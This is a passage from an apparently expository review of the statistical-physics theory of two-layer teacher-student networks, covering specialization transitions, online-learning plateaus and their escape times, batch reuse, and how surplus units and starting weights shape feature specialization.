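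Before specialization, the teacher's cubic and higher components act like noise in the labels. The optimal student fits the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, and its units have vanishing overlaps with individual teacher units. With 100 teacher units, a random rotation gives each student unit an overlap of about 0.1 with each teacher unit, which is consistent with the small overlaps that Zhou and colleagues observed at this stage.

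Barbier and colleagues call this state the universal phase because the error does not depend on whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. For a ReLU teacher with orthogonal units, the linear component makes up 73 percent of the output variance and the quadratic component 23 percent. A student in this phase could therefore explain about 97 percent of the variance without identifying any teacher unit.

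Above a critical data ratio, the optimal student specializes, meaning that its units align with single teacher units. The higher components, which looked like noise below this ratio, become usable information. How the error changes depends on the activation function. A ReLU student improves throughout the universal phase as it learns the quadratic component. With an odd activation such as tanh, which has no quadratic component, the error stays flat until the transition and then drops suddenly.

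One of their experiments tests whether the mixtures are merely a failure of training. They sampled from the posterior of a ReLU student with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, starting at the teacher's own weights. With 40,000 examples (α = 2), the student drifted away from this perfect solution. Its quadratic component still agreed substantially with the teacher's, as the theory predicts, but agreement in the cubic and higher components fell to zero. With 120,000 examples and a teacher whose units contribute unequally to the output, agreement in the higher components persisted. So with too little data, even a student that starts with monosemantic units (each matching one teacher unit) loses them as it continues to sample the posterior.

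These results are less rigorous than those for narrow networks. The calculation combines the replica method with integrals over large random matrices, and assumes that the outputs of different posterior students for the same input are jointly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it is exact for networks with one hidden layer when the activation function has no quadratic component. Otherwise it may be an approximation, although it matches their simulations closely. For a purely quadratic activation function and Gaussian weights, a numerical solution of the equations gives nonzero overlaps in networks with fewer hidden units than inputs, where the overlaps are provably zero. The free energy of this solution differs from that of the zero-overlap solution by at most about 1 percent, so numerical error could be responsible.

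For tanh students, the theory also extends to correlated inputs. It predicted the error on images of handwritten digits well, except when there were few examples. A random teacher network still supplied the labels, so this experiment does not show whether units come to represent parts of digits.

### Strongly weighted units come first

In the soft committee machine, all hidden units have the same output weight. Barbier and colleagues also let each teacher unit have its own output weight v, which multiplies the unit's activation before the sum. The labels depend more strongly on units with a large |v|, so the same number of examples carries more information about them. In effect, v acts as each unit's own signal-to-noise ratio.

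In one test, the teacher's output weights took four values, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, each shared by a quarter of its units. A strong unit (±1.34) contributed nine times as much variance to the output as a weak one (±0.45). As the data ratio α increased, student units aligned first with the strong teacher units and then, in a separate transition, with the weak ones. The second transition occurred at about α = 10 for tanh units and reduced the error much less than the first.

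When the output weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the single transition becomes a continuous sequence of transitions. At any given data ratio, the student has learned the teacher units whose output weights exceed a certain threshold and has no appreciable overlap with the rest. Barbier and colleagues found that the weakest units remained unlearned even at large data ratios. A wide network can therefore contain both specialized units and mixtures, and its critical data ratio marks only where the strongest units begin to separate.

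If all output weights are equal, almost all units specialize together, and the transition is more abrupt. Unequal output weights make specialization begin at a lower data ratio and narrow the range of ratios in which an unspecialized and a specialized state compete. They may also make the specialized state easier for training algorithms to reach.

### From shallow to deep layers

The same calculation covers networks with several hidden layers. In a network with two, the first hidden layer specializes before the second. A second-layer weight describes how strongly a second-layer unit depends on a particular first-layer unit, so the student cannot match that weight to the teacher's until it has identified the first-layer unit. In the equations, the second layer's overlap can be nonzero only if the first layer's is.

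A two-layer student can also learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix. This is another form of partial learning, similar to learning the quadratic component in a network with one hidden layer. The product gives a linear approximation of how the inputs affect the second layer, but it doesn't identify which units carry the effect.

For a tanh teacher with 200 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and Gaussian output weights, the second layer begins to specialize at about 112,000 examples, or 3.7 for each of its 30,000 weights. The first layer begins earlier. Specialization in the second layer starts with the weights that link the most influential units of both layers, then spreads to the weights between less influential units. First-layer units differ in influence even when all the final output weights are equal, because each first-layer unit feeds into a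 different random combination of second-layer units.

For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues solved only the case of activation functions without constant, linear or quadratic components. All layers then specialize at the same data ratio, though deeper layers have smaller overlaps beyond the transition, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer. The sequence of separate transitions from shallow to deep, found with two hidden layers, therefore does not hold for every deep network.

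### Training algorithms and the optimal solution

A real training run may not specialize even when the optimal student does. Barbier and colleagues compared several algorithms with the theory, mostly in networks with half as many hidden units as inputs.

The Metropolis method, a Monte Carlo simulation like those in the previous section, was used to sample the posterior for teachers with weights of ±1. When the output weights took only a few distinct values, the method found the specialized state only if it started close to the teacher. When it started from random weights, it got stuck, in some cases with a higher error than the universal phase.

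For Gaussian weights they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which also samples the posterior but uses gradients to make longer moves. From random weights, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there for a long time before slowly approaching the specialized state. This happened for ReLU students at α = 6 and tanh students at α = 5. The time to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs, and in small networks the delay can be short enough to miss. Barbier and colleagues found that tanh students with 150 inputs and equal output weights reached the specialized state from random weights.

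ADAM, a widely used gradient method, behaved similarly at α = 10. With equal teacher output weights, its error fell quickly, then plateaued, and fell further only after a number of updates that grew exponentially with N. For ReLU, the plateau was at twice the error of the universal phase, the error expected of a single student drawn from that phase. For tanh, the plateau was close to the universal phase's error.

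Extra hidden units lowered the error plateau but did not remove it or make the network specialize. Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU students with up to 500 hidden units on a teacher with 100. The largest student's error was about 1.2 times that of the universal phase, as expected from averaging five independent unspecialized students.

With two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached a state in which only the first layer had specialized, while ADAM's error stayed at the level of the universal phase.

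The exponential times come from simulations with at most a few hundred inputs and teachers whose output weights take one or a few values. For Gaussian output weights the tests were inconclusive, and ADAM reached a lower error than the universal phase when it had many examples. A different algorithm, which combines message passing with matrix methods, reliably achieves the error of the universal phase in polynomial time, but by construction it cannot specialize. It is not known whether any fast algorithm can do better for the hard teachers.

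### Does the transition disappear in wide networks?

Afanah and Rosenow (2025) appear to contradict these results in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*. They studied ReLU students at high training temperature and let the number of teacher units M be a finite fraction γ of the number of inputs. For small γ, they recovered the continuous transition near αβ = 2π, whether the student had half as many units as the teacher, the same number, twice as many, or at least as many units as there were inputs. For finite γ, the transition disappeared and the error decreased smoothly.

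Wide networks can be analyzed by replacing the individual overlaps with a few sums and expanding the error to second order in the overlaps. The important sum here is r, which is 1/K times the sum of the squared student-teacher overlaps. When the student and teacher have the same number of hidden units (K = M) and the sum of the student's weight vectors matches the sum of the teacher's, the remaining error is a constant minus r/(4π).

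A rotated student has the same r as a perfect copy, so this approximate error cannot tell the two apart. It contains no reward for aligning with a single teacher unit. What it rewards is moving the student's vectors into the M-dimensional space that the teacher's vectors span. Balancing this reward against the number of available weight settings gives, for large K,

αβ/2π = (1 − γ)/(1 − r) − γ/r.

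When γ is close to zero, r stays near zero up to αβ = 2π and then grows, which is the transition they found. When γ is finite, random student vectors already lie partly in the teacher's space, so r starts at γ. It then rises smoothly, with no point at which the student begins to find the teacher's space, and passes √γ at αβ = 2π. For γ = 0.1, r is 0.10 without data, 0.32 at αβ = 2π and 0.59 at twice that value.

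This suggests that the two results concern different changes. The sharp onset of learning the teacher's space disappears, and the smooth learning that replaces it resembles the gradual learning of the quadratic component in the universal phase. The specialization transition that Barbier and colleagues describe depends instead on the cubic and higher components, which the second-order expansion omits. In a narrow network the distinction hardly matters, because the higher components align the units as soon as the student finds the right space.

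This explanation is an inference. Afanah and Rosenow mention the work on proportional width in a closing note but do not compare the results. They do acknowledge that their expansion becomes inaccurate deep in the specialized phase. The two calculations also differ in that one assumes a high training temperature and orthogonal teacher vectors, while the other assumes a Bayes-optimal learner and random teacher vectors.

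Afanah and Rosenow made a further approximation that affects their result for γ = 1, where teacher, student and input all have the same size. The teacher's vectors then span the entire input space, so r equals 1 for every student, including an untrained one. They found a constant error of 1/4 − 3/(4π), about 0.011, and concluded that the student's vectors are effectively random. But they had dropped the squared overlaps between different student units because random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Each of these terms is small, about 1/N, but there are roughly N² of them. Restoring them raises the error of a student with random vectors to about 0.051. A student that had learned the linear and quadratic components perfectly and nothing else would have an error of 0.011. A high-temperature calculation with the full ReLU error at finite γ would show whether the specialization transition reappears.

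## Theory of training: the plateau and the escape from it

A student can stay unspecialized long after it has received enough data to specialize, as students did in several training runs in the previous section. This delay is measured in training steps rather than examples. The two numbers are equal in what physicists call online learning, where training uses each example once and then discards it. Zhou and colleagues note that large language models are currently trained in nearly this way, since most of their training text appears only once or twice.

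Online learning is also much easier to analyze. A fresh example is independent of the student's current weights, so the sums inside the hidden units remain Gaussian throughout training. Reusing examples breaks this independence, and Gabrié and colleagues describe the theory needed then as much more complicated.

### From weights to overlaps

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, reduced the training of a soft committee machine to a few equations for its overlaps. Their student has erf units and weight vectors that can change length. The student's output is a sum without the factor 1/√K, so its errors are K times as large as on the scale used so far.

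For each example ξ, gradient descent changes the weight vector of unit k by

(η/√N) · e · g′(xₖ) · ξ,

where η is the learning rate, e is the teacher's output minus the student's, xₖ is the weighted sum inside unit k, and g′ is the slope of the activation function. The dot product of this change with a teacher vector gives the change in the corresponding overlap. Each such change is tiny, of order 1/N, so over many examples the random parts average out. For large N the overlaps follow smooth curves:

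- dRₖₘ/dt = η⟨e g′(xₖ) yₘ⟩
- dQₖₗ/dt = η⟨e g′(xₖ) xₗ⟩ + η⟨e g′(xₗ) xₖ⟩ + η²⟨e² g′(xₖ) g′(xₗ)⟩

Here t = P/N = αK is the number of examples per input dimension, and yₘ is the sum inside teacher unit m. Qₖₗ is the dot product of student vectors k and l divided by N, so Qₖₖ is the squared length of vector k divided by N. Angle brackets denote averages over inputs. Because the sums are Gaussian, each average depends only on the overlaps. For K = M = 2 and N = 10,000, the equations track seven overlaps instead of 20,000 weights.

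### The symmetric plateau

A student with small random weights first moves quickly toward a symmetric state. The linear component of erf pushes every unit in the same direction, toward the sum of the teacher's vectors, and only the weaker cubic and higher components distinguish one teacher unit from another. With K = M, a small learning rate and orthogonal teacher vectors, the overlaps come to rest at

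Q = C = 1/(2K − 1) and R = 1/√(K(2K − 1)),

where Q is now the squared length of each student vector and C the overlap between two of them. Because Q equals C, the student's vectors are all identical. The cosine between a student and a teacher vector is R/√Q, or 1/√K.

In the high-temperature calculations, the unspecialized student's vectors had smaller cosines with the teacher's vectors, 1/K, and were nearly at right angles to one another. Most weight settings have large random components outside the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, so a student drawn at random has them. Gradient descent with a small learning rate removes these components. With three units, each cosine is then 0.58 instead of 0.33, and 0.58 is the highest cosine a vector can have with three orthogonal vectors at once.

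The error stays at (K/π)[π/6 − K arcsin(1/2K)] while the student is in this state, which gives the error curve its plateau. The symmetric state is unstable, however. If a student unit happens to overlap slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the difference grows exponentially, with a time constant of

τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2) / η.

The table shows a student with two hidden units learning from a teacher with two. The third row is an illustrative point early in the escape, calculated on the assumption that the student's vectors stay in the plane spanned by the teacher's vectors.

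| | Squared length | Overlaps of unit 1 | Cosines of unit 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with very small weights | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.333 |
| Plateau | 0.333 | 0.408, 0.408 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.0116 |
| Early escape | 0.353 | 0.508, 0.308 | 0.86, 0.52 | 0.0104 |
| End | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The error falls by more than 96 percent before either student unit prefers one teacher unit to the other. By the third row, student unit 1 clearly favors the first teacher unit, but the error has fallen only about a tenth from the plateau. In Saad and Solla's analysis, early specialization has little effect on the error because the growing difference between the overlaps does not change the error to first order.

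In some networks, the error first falls before the student begins to align with the teacher. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) analyzes units with a purely quadratic activation function, which has no linear component to pull them toward the teacher. The student's weight vectors first change length, which lowers the error while all the overlaps between different units remain negligible. When the student's units later begin to align with the teacher, each does so independently of the others.

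### Why the plateau length depends on a logarithm

For the two-unit student, τ is 15.2/η, or 152 examples per input when η = 0.1. Suppose the difference between the two overlaps of unit 1 is 0.02 when the student reaches the plateau. Growing tenfold, to the value in the third row of the table, takes τ ln 10, or about 350 examples per input. With 10,000 inputs, that is 3.5 million examples, or 175 per weight. If the initial difference were ten times smaller, the student would need another 3.5 million examples.

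The length of the plateau is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) also reports that the length depends logarithmically on the variance of the initial overlaps. For random starting weights the overlaps are of order 1/√N, so a network with a hundred times as many inputs spends only about 2.3 more time constants on the plateau, and the number of examples per input hardly changes.

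Saad and Solla's example has a much longer plateau than one would expect from random starting weights. They trained three units at η = 0.1 with initial overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹². Random vectors have overlaps this small only when the network has about 10²⁴ inputs. By the formula for τ, an overlap takes about 5,500 examples per input to grow from 10⁻¹² to 0.1, but about 500 to grow from 0.01 to 0.1. The three units in their example specialize at the same time, each on a different teacher unit.

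A higher learning rate shortens the plateau but raises its error. Individual examples push the student's vectors out of the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, and these pushes make the student's vectors longer through the η² term in the equations. For two units, an extra squared length of 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the plateau error of 0.0116. Above a rate of about √3π/K, the student can no longer converge to a perfect copy of the teacher.

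When K is large, the time constant is about 2πK/η. At the highest usable learning rate, one time constant therefore corresponds to roughly 1.2NK² examples, compared with only NK weights, provided that a formula derived for small rates still holds there. In the high-temperature calculations, the erf students also needed on the order of NK² examples to leave the unspecialized state.

Straat and Biehl (2019) derived the corresponding equations for ReLU in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*. In their first experiments, ReLU students behaved much like students with sigmoidal units. ReLU students therefore seem to go through a plateau during training even though their equilibrium transition is continuous.

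### Four stages in a wide network

At proportional width, the number of overlaps grows as K², and Saad and Solla's equations no longer reduce the problem to a few numbers. Zhou and colleagues found a way around this for online learning. Their student and teacher have equal widths, and all output weights are fixed at the same value. The teacher's weights are random Gaussian numbers. They divide training into four stages:

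1. At the start, the student's vectors are random, and all overlaps with the teacher are of order 1/√N.
2. The student learns the linear component of the teacher's function in about N/η steps and the quadratic component in about N²/η steps. The individual overlaps remain of order 1/√N.
3. A substantial share of the student's units develop large overlaps with single teacher units. This is specialization.
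4. The matched overlaps settle at their final values, while the unmatched ones stay small.

For ReLU units with N = K = 100 and η = 0.1, their equations give time constants of about 2,000 steps for the linear component and 160,000 for the quadratic one. Specialization takes a few million steps, according to the growth equation described below.

The second stage is simple to describe because a histogram of the overlaps follows a bell curve. Zhou and colleagues assume that any small group of overlaps is jointly Gaussian. The mean and variance, which the linear and quadratic components control, then determine all the higher averages in the equations. The resulting equations predicted the measured error closely up to the plateau. For an activation function with only linear and quadratic components, which never leads to specialization, the equations remained accurate until the error reached zero.

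On this plateau, the student has learned the teacher's vectors only up to a rotation, as in the universal phase of the previous section. Its error is twice the combined strength of the cubic and higher components, because the student lacks the teacher's version of them and adds an unrelated version of its own.

On the plateau, the hidden units of the narrow network are copies of one another and overlap strongly with every teacher unit, whereas those of the wide network differ from one another and each overlap only slightly with every teacher unit.

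Specialization begins when some overlaps separate from the bell curve. Zhou and colleagues have a small set of equations that reproduces the whole training run with five numbers when the student starts as a noisy copy of the teacher, but such a student has already passed the transition. They have no small set of equations for specialization from a random start, and instead estimate when it begins.

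### The time to specialization

The estimate follows a single overlap ω between a student unit and a teacher unit. On the plateau, the student already matches the linear and quadratic components, so these no longer contribute to the average change in ω. The first component that does has degree r, the lowest Hermite degree above two in the activation function. This specialization exponent is 3 for tanh and ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU that levels off at a negative value). It is 4 for ReLU, which has no cubic component. On average, the overlap grows as

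dω/dP ≈ 2rηε²ω^(r−1) / (KN),

where ε² is the strength of the degree-r component (not the generalization error).

In the narrow network, the growth rate was proportional to the difference between overlaps, which made the escape time logarithmic in the initial difference. Here the growth rate is proportional to ω² or ω³, so the overlap spends nearly all of the escape time growing slowly from its small initial value. The escape time is proportional to KN/(ηω₀^(r−2)), where ω₀ is the overlap at the beginning of the plateau.

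Each student unit can specialize on any of K teacher units, and the one with the largest initial overlap starts with an advantage. The largest of K random overlaps is about √(2 ln K) times the typical one, or 3.6 times for K = 560, so ω₀ is of order √(ln K / K). The feature a unit comes to represent depends largely on these random overlaps at the start of the plateau.

Inserting ω₀ gives the first time law, which assumes a fixed learning rate and ignores the randomness of individual examples. That randomness makes the weight vectors longer, and rescaling them to their original length shrinks every overlap slightly. At the start of the plateau, this shrinkage can cancel the overlaps' growth unless the learning rate is below a limit proportional to ω₀^(r−2). Because this limit falls as the network gets wider, training at the largest allowed rate follows a second, steeper time law.

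| | r = 3 (tanh, ELU) | r = 4 (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Any r, fixed learning rate | K^(1+r/2) / (ln K)^((r−2)/2) | same formula |
| Steps at a fixed learning rate | K^2.5 / √(ln K) | K³ / ln K |
| Any r, largest admissible rate | K^r / (ln K)^(r−2) | same formula |
| Steps at the largest admissible rate | K³ / ln K | K⁴ / (ln K)² |

These formulas give only the growth with K, not the constant factors, and assume that N grows in proportion to K.

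When the width and number of inputs of a ReLU network both double, specialization at a fixed learning rate takes 8 times as many steps without the logarithmic correction, and about 7.1 times as many with it if K goes from 280 to 560. At the largest admissible rate, the factors are 16 and 12.7. The number of weights grows only fourfold, so with each doubling online training uses 1.8 times as many examples per weight at the fixed rate and 3.2 times as many at the largest, while the number an optimal learner needs per weight stays the same.

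A single student unit needs about N^(r−1) examples to learn from a single teacher unit whose lowest component has degree r. The wide network needs K times as many at the largest admissible learning rate, because each teacher unit contributes only a small part of the output and the student must detect it among the others.

The amount of training data may explain why online training gives these power laws, while the time to leave the plateau grew exponentially with N in the previous section. Those experiments reused a training set with a fixed number of examples per weight. In online training, the number of examples grows faster than the number of weights, and the additional data may remove the barrier that traps a student with a fixed training set. Neither group of experiments tests this explanation directly.

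### How the quadratic component reduces noise

Zhou and colleagues tested the estimate with activation functions that combined a linear component, a quadratic component and one component of degree 3, 4, 5 or 6. They kept the learning rate at 0.1 and defined the onset as the time when the average matched overlap rose 0.1 above its plateau value. In networks with up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden units, the onset followed the first, noise-free law.

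By the noise estimate for r = 4, noise should be harmless only if the learning rate times a, the average squared slope of the activation function, is well below about ln K / K. In the experiment with r = 4, this product was 0.2, while ln K / K is 0.011 at K = 560. The students still specialized without the delay that this comparison would imply.

The proposed explanation is a mechanism called quadratic shielding. Each gradient step multiplies the current error by the slope of the student's output with respect to its weights. On the plateau, the error comes entirely from the higher components and has size ε, but the slope still includes the large linear and quadratic components. A single example can therefore move the weights much more than the average drift, which is of order ε².

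Most of this push disturbs the match in the linear or quadratic component, and further training soon restores the match. Only the part that rotates the student's vectors accumulates. Such a rotation leaves the linear and quadratic components unchanged, so this part of the push involves only the higher components and has size ε². The accumulated variance is therefore of order ε⁴ rather than ε².

The admissible learning rate rises by a factor of a/ε². For ReLU, a is 1/2 and ε² is 1/(48π), so the factor is about 75. At the largest admissible rate, the time to specialization falls by the same factor, but its dependence on K does not change. In the experiment with r = 4, the quantity that must stay below ln K / K is 0.2 without shielding and about 0.0007 with it. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, even the lower value would exceed ln K / K in a much wider network.

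The argument assumes that the corrections keep the weights close to the bottom of the groove, which gradient descent does not guarantee at each step. To test this, Zhou and colleagues placed 16 copies of a student at the same point on the plateau and trained each on different examples from the same teacher. They measured how quickly the copies' overlaps diverged, using networks with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. Over periods shorter than the time needed to correct the quadratic component, the variance grew at a rate proportional to ε². Over longer periods the rate was proportional to ε⁴, as predicted. The test supports the assumption for r = 3 and r = 4 at this size, but the time laws also require that the leading overlaps keep growing on average, which Zhou and colleagues checked only numerically.

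### How the activation function shapes specialization

The higher components also determine how student units pair with teacher units. Zhou and colleagues found three patterns in networks with 50 inputs and 200 hidden units.

Beyond its linear component, ReLU has only even components, which have the same value for a vector and its opposite. A student unit can therefore move toward an overlap of +1 or −1, usually depending on the sign of its initial leading overlap. Both signs are stable in the final stage. With fixed output weights, only a student whose units all have the correct sign can match the teacher perfectly, so ReLU students get stuck with a remaining error. Units with the wrong sign are still specialized, like those in the negatively specialized state found in equilibrium. A score based on the size of the overlap would count them as matched, but one based on the signed overlap would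 not.

For tanh, all components are odd, and the sign matters. There is no quadratic stage, so the student specializes directly after learning the linear component. During the transition, some pairs of student units temporarily point in opposite directions. Their outputs cancel, which can lower the error by removing the contribution of two badly aligned units. The pairs later separate, and every student unit aligns with a teacher unit and has the correct sign.

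ELU has both odd and even components. Student units with this activation learn the correct sign and do not form canceling pairs, but several may first align with the same teacher unit, leaving other teacher units unmatched. Training later resolves these duplicates into a one-to-one assignment. Each duplicate already represents a single feature before then, so individual units can become monosemantic before the student represents all the features.

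### What changes when examples return

All these time laws assume fresh examples. Reusing examples can change which directions gradient descent finds quickly, as *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed for teachers with few directions.

One of their teachers has a single unit with the activation function z³ − 3z, where z is the weighted sum of the inputs. The label is uncorrelated with z, so the student learns nothing about the teacher's direction from the first gradient step, but the step leaves a trace of each example in the weights. When the same example is used again, a student unit's weighted sum contains a term proportional to that example's label, and the activation function turns this term into powers of the label. The cube of the label is correlated with z, so the student learns the teacher's direction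 in the second step. With 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, two steps on the same examples were enough, whereas a student trained on fresh examples did not learn the direction in the time they tested.

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reports the same contrast for students whose width grows with the number of inputs. After two steps on the same batch, the weights can align with directions that have no linear correlation with the label, but they never do if the second step uses a fresh batch.

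Dandi and colleagues name specialization in a committee machine as an exception. Let y₁ and y₂ be the sums inside two teacher units. Exchanging them leaves the label unchanged but reverses the sign of y₁ − y₂, so no function of the label can be correlated with this difference, which a student needs in order to tell the two units apart. With a number of examples proportional to N, gradient descent cannot learn such a direction in any fixed number of steps as N grows, even if it reuses the examples, so the symmetric plateau remains.

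Training on a fixed set of examples can save data. In the experiments of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, erf students with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units specialized on a fixed set of about 12,500 examples. Saad and Solla's formulas suggest that an online student of this size would need about 60,000 fresh examples for just one time constant, even at the highest usable learning rate. The comparison is rough because the two models treat weight lengths and output scale differently.

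Fan and Wang (2026) connect the two kinds of training in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*. They derived exact equations for gradient descent that repeatedly draws from a fixed set of examples, with the number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. As the number of examples per input grows, their equations turn into those of Saad and Solla. With limited data, the start of learning depends on the lowest Hermite degree available after any transformation of the label, rather than the lowest degree in the label itself. Their theory covers a fixed number of hidden units. Nobody has yet derived a time law for specialization at proportional width with reused examples, and the exponent r may not be the right quantity in that case.

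### Correlated inputs and fixed output weights

The symmetry of the plateau also depends on the inputs. Saad and Solla, as well as Zhou and colleagues, use independent inputs with equal variance, so no teacher unit is easier to find than another. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) instead uses inputs whose variances differ widely between directions, following a power law. The student's overlaps then settle at a different plateau value for each of the M teacher units, so they favor some of the teacher's features before the escape begins. The height and length of the plateau can also vary from one random start to another, and this variation does not disappear as N grows, so a single calculated time no longer describes every run.

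Fixed output weights are a further restriction. They prevent a ReLU unit with the wrong sign from compensating through its output weight and give all teacher units the same influence on the label. In the equilibrium theory of the previous section, unequal output weights make the most influential units specialize first. Zhou and colleagues left trainable output weights to future work, so it is unknown whether online training follows the same order at proportional width.

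## Experiments on surplus units and starting weights

Most of the students described so far had as many hidden units as the teacher. In practice, people don't know how many units a task requires and usually train networks that are larger than necessary. A student with K > M can reach zero error whether its surplus units contribute nothing to the output or share the teacher's features with other units. Which of these happens depends on the activation function, on whether training also changes the output weights, and on the starting weights.

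### One teacher unit and two student units

The smallest case has M = 1 and K = 2. Let B be the teacher's weight vector, and let v₁ and v₂ be the student's output weights. The table compares a student in which one unit produces the entire output with a student in which both units contribute equally.

| Activation | Output weights | Error with one active unit | Lowest error with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
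| ReLU | fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| erf | fixed at 1 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| ReLU or erf | trained | 0 | 0 |

Halving the length of a ReLU unit's weight vector halves its output for every input. The outputs of two units with weight vector B/2 therefore sum exactly to the output of a teacher with weight vector B. The same is true of two units with vectors B/4 and 3B/4, or B and 0.

An erf unit with a shorter vector levels off later, so its output is not a scaled-down copy of the original's. With fixed output weights, the best equal split uses two vectors 0.39 times as long as B and leaves an error of 0.0044, compared with 0.167 for a student that always outputs zero. This state is unstable because lengthening one vector and shortening the other reduces the error further, so training leads toward one active unit and one silent one. If the output weights are trained too, both units can copy B exactly and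 the student can match the teacher without error, as long as v₁ and v₂ add up to 1.

Sharing a feature in this way is redundancy, which differs from mixing several features in one unit. A ReLU student with output weights fixed at 1 cannot mix features if its error is zero. Each ReLU unit's output has a crease where the unit switches on, and these creases cannot cancel when the output weights are positive. A student that matches its teacher exactly can therefore have creases only where the teacher does, so each of its active units must lie along a single teacher vector.

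### Selective erf students and redundant ReLU students

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) extended Saad and Solla's theory of online learning to students with surplus units. They proved that the theory's equations become exact for large N when the activation function is smooth and bounded.

In their first experiments, Goldt and colleagues fixed all output weights at 1 and added a little noise to the teacher's labels. A student with five hidden units learned from a teacher with two, and both networks took 784-dimensional inputs. In the erf student, two units matched the two teacher units, and the other three carried no information about the teacher. In the ReLU student, all five units overlapped with teacher units. Goldt and colleagues attributed the difference to how easily a sum of ReLU units can be rewritten as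 a sum with a different number of units.

The surplus erf units were not harmless. Each behaves as if it were learning from a teacher unit with zero weights, so it follows the noise in the labels. For a small learning rate η and noise variance σ², the final error is

(ησ²/2π)(K − M + M/√3).

With two teacher units, three surplus student units make this error 3.6 times as large.

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) proves that several ReLU student units can share one teacher unit. The proof covers one teacher unit and two or more student units, with fixed output weights and small random starting weights. All student units first turn toward the teacher while their vectors are still short. At the end of this phase, no unit's component along the teacher's direction is more than twice any other's. The vectors then grow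 until they jointly match the teacher's length. After that, training slowly corrects small sideways deviations that nearly cancel in the sum. The error falls as 1/t³ with training time t, so training ten times as long reduces it a thousandfold. With a single student unit, the error falls exponentially.

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, the erf students were no longer selective and became redundant like the ReLU students. With M = 2, K = 5 and 500 inputs, two student units aligned with the first teacher unit and three with the second. The output weights within each group added up to roughly the teacher's output weight. Unlike the temporary duplicates that form in ELU students of equal width, these remained at the end of training. Averaging several noisy copies reduces the noise, so for M = 1 and a small learning rate, the final error falls as 1/K. Goldt and colleagues call this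 the denoising solution.

The erf and ReLU students also differed in their starting weights, which had variance 1 for the erf students and 1/√N, or about 0.04 for 784 inputs, for the ReLU students. The first experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the activation function from that of the starting weights.

### A race between two pathways

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, argue that the starting weights matter more than the activation function. They chose starting weights for both layers that reversed the earlier pattern, and trained one ReLU student and one erf student for up to 80 million steps. The ReLU student ended with sparse overlap matrices because only a few of its units were active, and these represented the teacher units selectively. The erf student's matrices were dense, with many active units that represented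 the teacher redundantly. These two selected runs show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

Their explanation uses a linear network with two hidden units, each forming a pathway from the inputs to the output. Suppose that unit i has output weight vᵢ and an input vector of length uᵢ that already points in the right direction. It then contributes cᵢ = vᵢuᵢ, and the two contributions must add up to a target c*. If e = c* − c₁ − c₂ is the part still missing, gradient descent with a small learning rate gives

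- duᵢ/dt = vᵢe
- dvᵢ/dt = uᵢe

It follows that vᵢ² and uᵢ² always change by the same amount. Their difference, the imbalance bᵢ = vᵢ² − uᵢ², therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. The contribution grows as

dcᵢ/dt = √(bᵢ² + 4cᵢ²) · e.

A pathway with a large imbalance therefore learns quickly from the start, while one with a small imbalance learns slowly until its own contribution has grown. Both depend on the same e, which shrinks as either learns.

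Jarvis and colleagues define a pathway's escaping time as the moment its contribution rises above a small threshold, and its hitting time as the moment its contribution comes within a small threshold of its final value. They say the network specializes if the faster pathway's hitting time comes before the slower pathway's escaping time.

In one example, the target is 1, the thresholds are 0.05, and two pathways with imbalances of 10 and 0.1 initially contribute nothing. Alone, the first would have a hitting time of t = 0.30 and the second an escaping time of t = 0.45. Together, they end up contributing 0.99 and 0.01, because almost no error is left to drive the second pathway by the time it could have escaped.

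Jarvis and colleagues plotted the outcome for many pairs of imbalances and describe a clear phase transition between shared and specialized solutions. The equations suggest a more gradual change. When both pathways start with zero contribution and positive imbalances b₁ and b₂, their contributions stay in the ratio b₁ : b₂ throughout training. For example, imbalances of 10 and 5 lead to a split of two thirds to one third. The location of any boundary between shared and specialized solutions therefore depends on the chosen thresholds, unlike the critical data ratios of the equilibrium theory.

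The model explains how many units carry a feature but not how units come to separate several features, because linear units cannot specialize on different teacher units.

### The same function with different units

A nonlinear network allows a cleaner test, because multiplying a ReLU unit's output weight by a positive factor and dividing its input vector by the same factor leaves its function unchanged. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, used this to compare students that differ only in the imbalance between their input and output weights.

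In both students, all K units start with the same direction, at most 60 degrees from that of the single teacher unit, and each contributes 1/K. In the first student, all units have the same imbalance, so they stay identical and each ends with 1/K of the feature. In the second, one unit has imbalance +D, meaning a large output weight and a short input vector, and the rest have imbalance −D. Wang proved that for large enough D, the +D unit ends with the whole feature and the contributions of the others fall to zero.

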